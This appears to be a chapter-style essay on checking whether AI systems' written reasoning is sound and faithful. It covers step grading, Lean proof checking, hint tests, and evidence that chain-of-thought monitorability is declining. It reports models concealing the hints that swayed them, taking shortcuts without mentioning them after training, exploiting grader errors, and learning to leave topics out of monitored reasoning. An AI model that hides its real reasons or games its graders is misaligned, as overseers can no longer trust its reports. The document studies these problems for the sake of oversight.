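A validator could treat this text as a justification, an argument judged on its own merits. If the income figure, the arithmetic and the limit are correct, the refusal follows from the bank's policy, whoever wrote the argument. A validator could also treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The model might have refused because of the applicant's postcode and written the sentences about income to fit, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this. A US bank needs the record to be accurate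 too, because Regulation B requires the stated reasons for a refusal to be the actual ones.

A model's written reasoning can correctly justify an answer but misdescribe how the model reached it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was the schoolbook method, which gives the right sum but is not the method the model had used.

### Grading each step

A right answer can come from a wrong step. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A teacher who marks only final answers will sometimes reward the trick.

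Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often language models reach correct answers with mistakes in their written steps. They trained a model with 70 billion weights on school word problems in several ways. For each version, they asked people to look for mistakes in the written steps for 200 problems it had answered correctly.

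Some versions of the model learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others learned to imitate solutions written by people, and some of these then learned from a step grader. The grader was a second network that estimated, after every step, whether the solution was still correct. It learned from labels by annotators, who read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first serious mistake in each. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one.

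| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions, then step grading | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

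The first two versions gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the first had flawed reasoning behind its right answers nearly twice as often. Checking only the final answers would have missed most of that difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

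Graders trained only on final answers also did surprisingly well. Their verdicts agreed more closely with people's labels for individual steps than with the final-answer labels used to train them. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to these problems.

Six months later, OpenAI tried step grading on a larger scale and on harder problems, from mathematics competitions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They mostly saw solutions that the current grader rated highly but that had a wrong final answer.

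The grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. If it gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one of those steps has only a 10% chance, the score drops to about 6%. In a test on 500 problems, the grader picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time.

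The step grader chose correctly on 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in training. A grader trained on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. Because the two graders had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. The grader trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of data.

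These scores all measure final answers. They show that a grader that checks steps is better at finding right answers, but they don't show how many of the solutions it chose contained a flawed step, which was the more important question for Uesato and colleagues.

### Graders that need checking themselves

Step labels from people are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists some, including labels that a program constructs and graders trained with formal verification tools. Others have extended step grading to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to biologists' written laboratory procedures.

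*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader without step labels. The grader writes out its reasoning about a solution, predicts whether the outcome is correct, and receives a reward only if the prediction is right. The idea is that it must detect bad steps to predict bad outcomes. This works when the steps determine the outcome, so it does little to train the grader to flag the error of the pupil who got the right answer by striking out the sixes.

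According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing learned graders typically failed on mathematics harder than their training problems, and did worse than a general language model prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained on a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's systematic errors, which raises its scores without improving its reasoning.

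A step grader is also a learned model, so a validator who relies on one has to ask whether it accepts steps for the right reasons. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* raises a similar objection and favors fixed checks that a program can carry out exactly.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics a program can check every step. A proof checker accepts an argument only if each line follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a tiny example, a proof that if A is true then B implies A:

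- Assume A.
- Assume B as well.
- A is true, by the first line.
- So B implies A.

Each line names its rule and the lines it depends on, and a program needs no understanding of A or B to confirm them.

Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians now use, can check proofs with many thousands of steps. The author writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and a core program checks the result. This program is small enough for experts to review closely. An author who wants to leave a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry", and Lean then displays a warning that the proof is incomplete.

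An AI system's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has passed this test. The conjecture concerns walks along the edges of shapes with flat faces. On a cube, which has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, nobody needs more than 3 edges to get from one corner to another. The conjecture held that for shapes with n faces in d dimensions, the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d. OpenAI released the disproof on 24 November 2026, and Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, reported on it that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

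Lean checked the proof without any information about the model that wrote it. The model may have found the argument by a method no mathematician would recognise, or by a lucky guess, and the proof would be just as sound. The work of checking depends on the length of the proof, not the size of the model, so this method works for the largest frontier systems as well as for a network with a hundred units.

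A Lean proof is about shapes or numbers and doesn't mention the model. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, used a network's mechanism to construct proofs about the network, and these proofs became weaker as more parts of the network interacted.

The guarantee covers one theorem at a time. A model whose last thousand proofs were all valid may still write an invalid one, but this does little harm because the checker will reject it. Nobody therefore has to estimate the model's failure rate with the 3/n rule.

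### What has to be formal first

Machine-checked proofs require a field whose theory people can write down as exact statements. Mathematics, much of computer science, and some rules in law and finance qualify. Bench-Capon's welfare benefit has six precise conditions, so a model could attach to each decision a proof that the applicant meets them. But an ordinary program could make the same decision directly. Proof checkers are most useful when proofs are hard to find but easy to check.

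Medicine has no such list of axioms. A hospital could formalise a treatment guideline, but most medical knowledge concerns what usually happens, and doctors often disagree about when an exception applies. A checker also does not test whether its premises are true. If someone enters the premises that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia and that low-risk patients can go home, the checker will accept a valid proof that a patient with asthma, other things being equal, is a better candidate for going home. The first premise is wrong, and only medical knowledge can correct it.

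A person also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed a limit of n − d edges, and Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. If someone had written that limit into the formal statement by mistake, Lean would have accepted a disproof of a claim already known to be false.

Other mistakes in a formal statement are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when working with them. This can make a formula that is true on paper false in Lean, or the reverse. Assumptions can also contradict each other by accident. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem about patients who are both under 18 and over 65 is easy to prove but applies to no one. Still, a formal statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert can realistically review them.

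### Planting a hint

A proof checker determines whether an argument is valid, but not whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. To study this, researchers measure the *faithfulness* of a chain of thought, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

The usual test combines a causal validity check with a reading of the text. Ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark from the user that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced it, at least where the model answers the same question consistently. The researcher then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint:

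faithfulness rate = (answers changed by the hint where the text mentions it) / (all answers changed by the hint).

If a hint changes 40 answers and the text mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the worked examples before the question so that the position of the right option followed a pattern, or they attributed an answer to someone with authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but the models gave other reasons for their answers and didn't mention the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which a model wrote that it could see no hint in the question but used the hint anyway.

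Those early models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail was not evidence of honesty. Even these rates may be an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do.

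Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how the developer trained the model than on the model's size. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A validator who reads only the explanation in the final answer would therefore miss most of these mentions.

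These percentages are imprecise because they depend on whether a passing reference counts as a mention. Three automatic methods of deciding this gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. When the hint was a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider option C first and find a good argument for it. The text would then correctly record the argument that led to the answer and omit only why the model considered C first. This objection is fair for some hints but less useful to the bank. If an applicant's postcode leads a model to look harder for reasons to refuse, the bank needs to know about the postcode even if the reasons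 are good.

Hint tests therefore support treating a mention of the postcode in the chain of thought as good evidence of a problem, but its absence as weak evidence that there is none. Young cites Bowen Baker and colleagues for the similar view that reading a chain of thought can be very useful for catching bad behaviour even if it is not fully faithful.

### Editing the text

Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model writes that 5 boxes of 12 eggs make 60 eggs, and that removing 8 broken ones leaves 52. A researcher changes the 60 to 70 and lets the model continue from there. An answer of 62 would show that the model used the edited number.

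An answer of 52 is harder to interpret. The model may have computed the answer before writing anything, in which case the text didn't affect it, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it. Cutting the text short avoids this ambiguity because there is no mistake to correct. If the model gives the same answer after reading only the first line of its reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest.

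Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models in both ways and also paraphrased it. Young reports that the answers depended on the text much more on some tasks than on others. A validator therefore can't assume that the result of a faithfulness test on arithmetic also holds for medical questions.

One kind of reasoning text is faithful by design. Qing Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a short program and then ran the program to get the answer. Because the program produced the answer, it is an exact record of how the answer was reached. But it doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did, and many questions can't be translated into a program.

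### How much a model can work out without writing

Until recently there was good reason to expect hard reasoning to appear in the text. A transformer computes each word in a fixed number of layers, say 100. Each layer can use only the results of lower layers, so a calculation that never passes through the text can have at most 100 sequential steps. To go further, the model has to write out an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued for this reason that long serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought.

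The limit depends on how much a model can do in one pass, and this has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute measures it by having models solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got past problems of about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty and come from a Chinese news report on the institute's study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

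An independent estimate is consistent with this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks, including puzzles, programming and science questions, to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without written steps. That length was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. On competition mathematics, the share of problems solved without written steps rose from 39% to 77%.

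That estimate depends on the awkward assumption that Astra would fail all of ten imaginary sets of very long tasks. The testers added these sets because Astra did so well on the existing tasks that the results no longer showed where its limit was. Without them, the figure was 2.5 hours. The average also combines very different results, and Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles. Success half the time is a low standard. With the same assumption, the task length at which Astra succeeded 80% of the time was about a minute and a half.

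Even so, the change was abrupt. Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of such tasks doubled roughly every year. At that pace, going from 3 minutes to 15 would take more than two years.

These tests remove a reason for believing Astra's chains of thought, but they don't show that the chains are false, because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still solve it in writing. The 2025 argument applied only to long reasoning, and many decisions that validators care about need only a little. A doctor would need perhaps a minute to suspect pre-eclampsia in the pregnant patient described earlier, and a loan officer could decide on an ordinary application in a few minutes. A frontier system may now be able to settle such cases before it writes anything.

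The testers also added the numbers 1 to 500 after each question, which raised Astra's score on competition problems by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. So when extra text improves a model's score, a validator can't infer that the content of the text caused the improvement.

### Why the text is becoming less informative

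Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the causes at OpenAI. One is ordinary progress in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers measure this by *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without written steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and wants all the leading companies to publish the relation for their own models. Since lower perplexity is what this stage of training aims for,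 developers can hardly avoid the effect by training more carefully.

Changes to a model's design can increase how much reasoning it does outside the text. In September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers more than once before it writes a word. Four passes through 100 layers would allow 400 sequential steps instead of 100. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who fears that developers will extend the technique until models reason almost entirely in their activations.

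Astra reportedly makes limited use of the technique, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving the usefulness of chains of thought is a core goal of the company's research. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI did report "a substantial decrease" in how well readers can monitor the model through its chain of thought (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). It is not clear how much of this decrease is due to recurrent depth.

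Later stages of training also affect a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Testers measure this control by telling a model to solve a problem while leaving a certain topic out of its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, which suggested that the text was closely tied to how they solved the problem. By November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues had found that both reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and training on text written by other models can increase control. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Security Institute also found recent models better at leaving topics out, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave the models explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they leave things out unprompted.

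An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, was more reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how much readers could learn from a model's chain of thought, and that longer chains were generally more informative. It also described a trade-off that a bank or hospital could make. A smaller model that writes more can match the ability of a larger one that writes less, and its text is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

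### When training rewards the wording

Step grading teaches a model to write steps that a grader accepts, which improves the written reasoning as a justification. It can also make the text a less accurate record of the model's reasoning, because the model can earn the same reward by reasoning better or by describing the same reasoning differently.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, in the everyday sense of getting credit for a task without doing it properly. The penalty was supposed to depend on what the model did, but it also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its chain of thought would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning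 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This was a single training run that nobody had planned as an experiment. It fits a result Young reports from Chen and colleagues, in which models rewarded for exploiting hints mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows that policy does not grade the steps in the private chain of thought, but could still grade the explanation in the final answer, where a reader mainly wants a sound argument.

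In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) hope to avoid the problem by rewarding a chain of thought for its *mutual information* with the model's output, which measures how much reading the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. If a lender's model approves half of all applications, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. A text that always reveals the decision removes the whole bit, and one that is the same for every applicant removes none. The reward needs no labels and no list of forbidden thoughts, so it gives the model no particular content to hide.

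They tested it on three models whose reasoning text had become less informative through earlier training, and it helped in all three. In models without this problem, it also made the text more relevant to the final answer. But text can predict a decision perfectly without giving the reason for it. "The repayments are too high, so refuse" removes all uncertainty about the decision, even if the model refused because of the postcode. To find out whether the postcode affected the decision, the bank still has to change it and run the model again.
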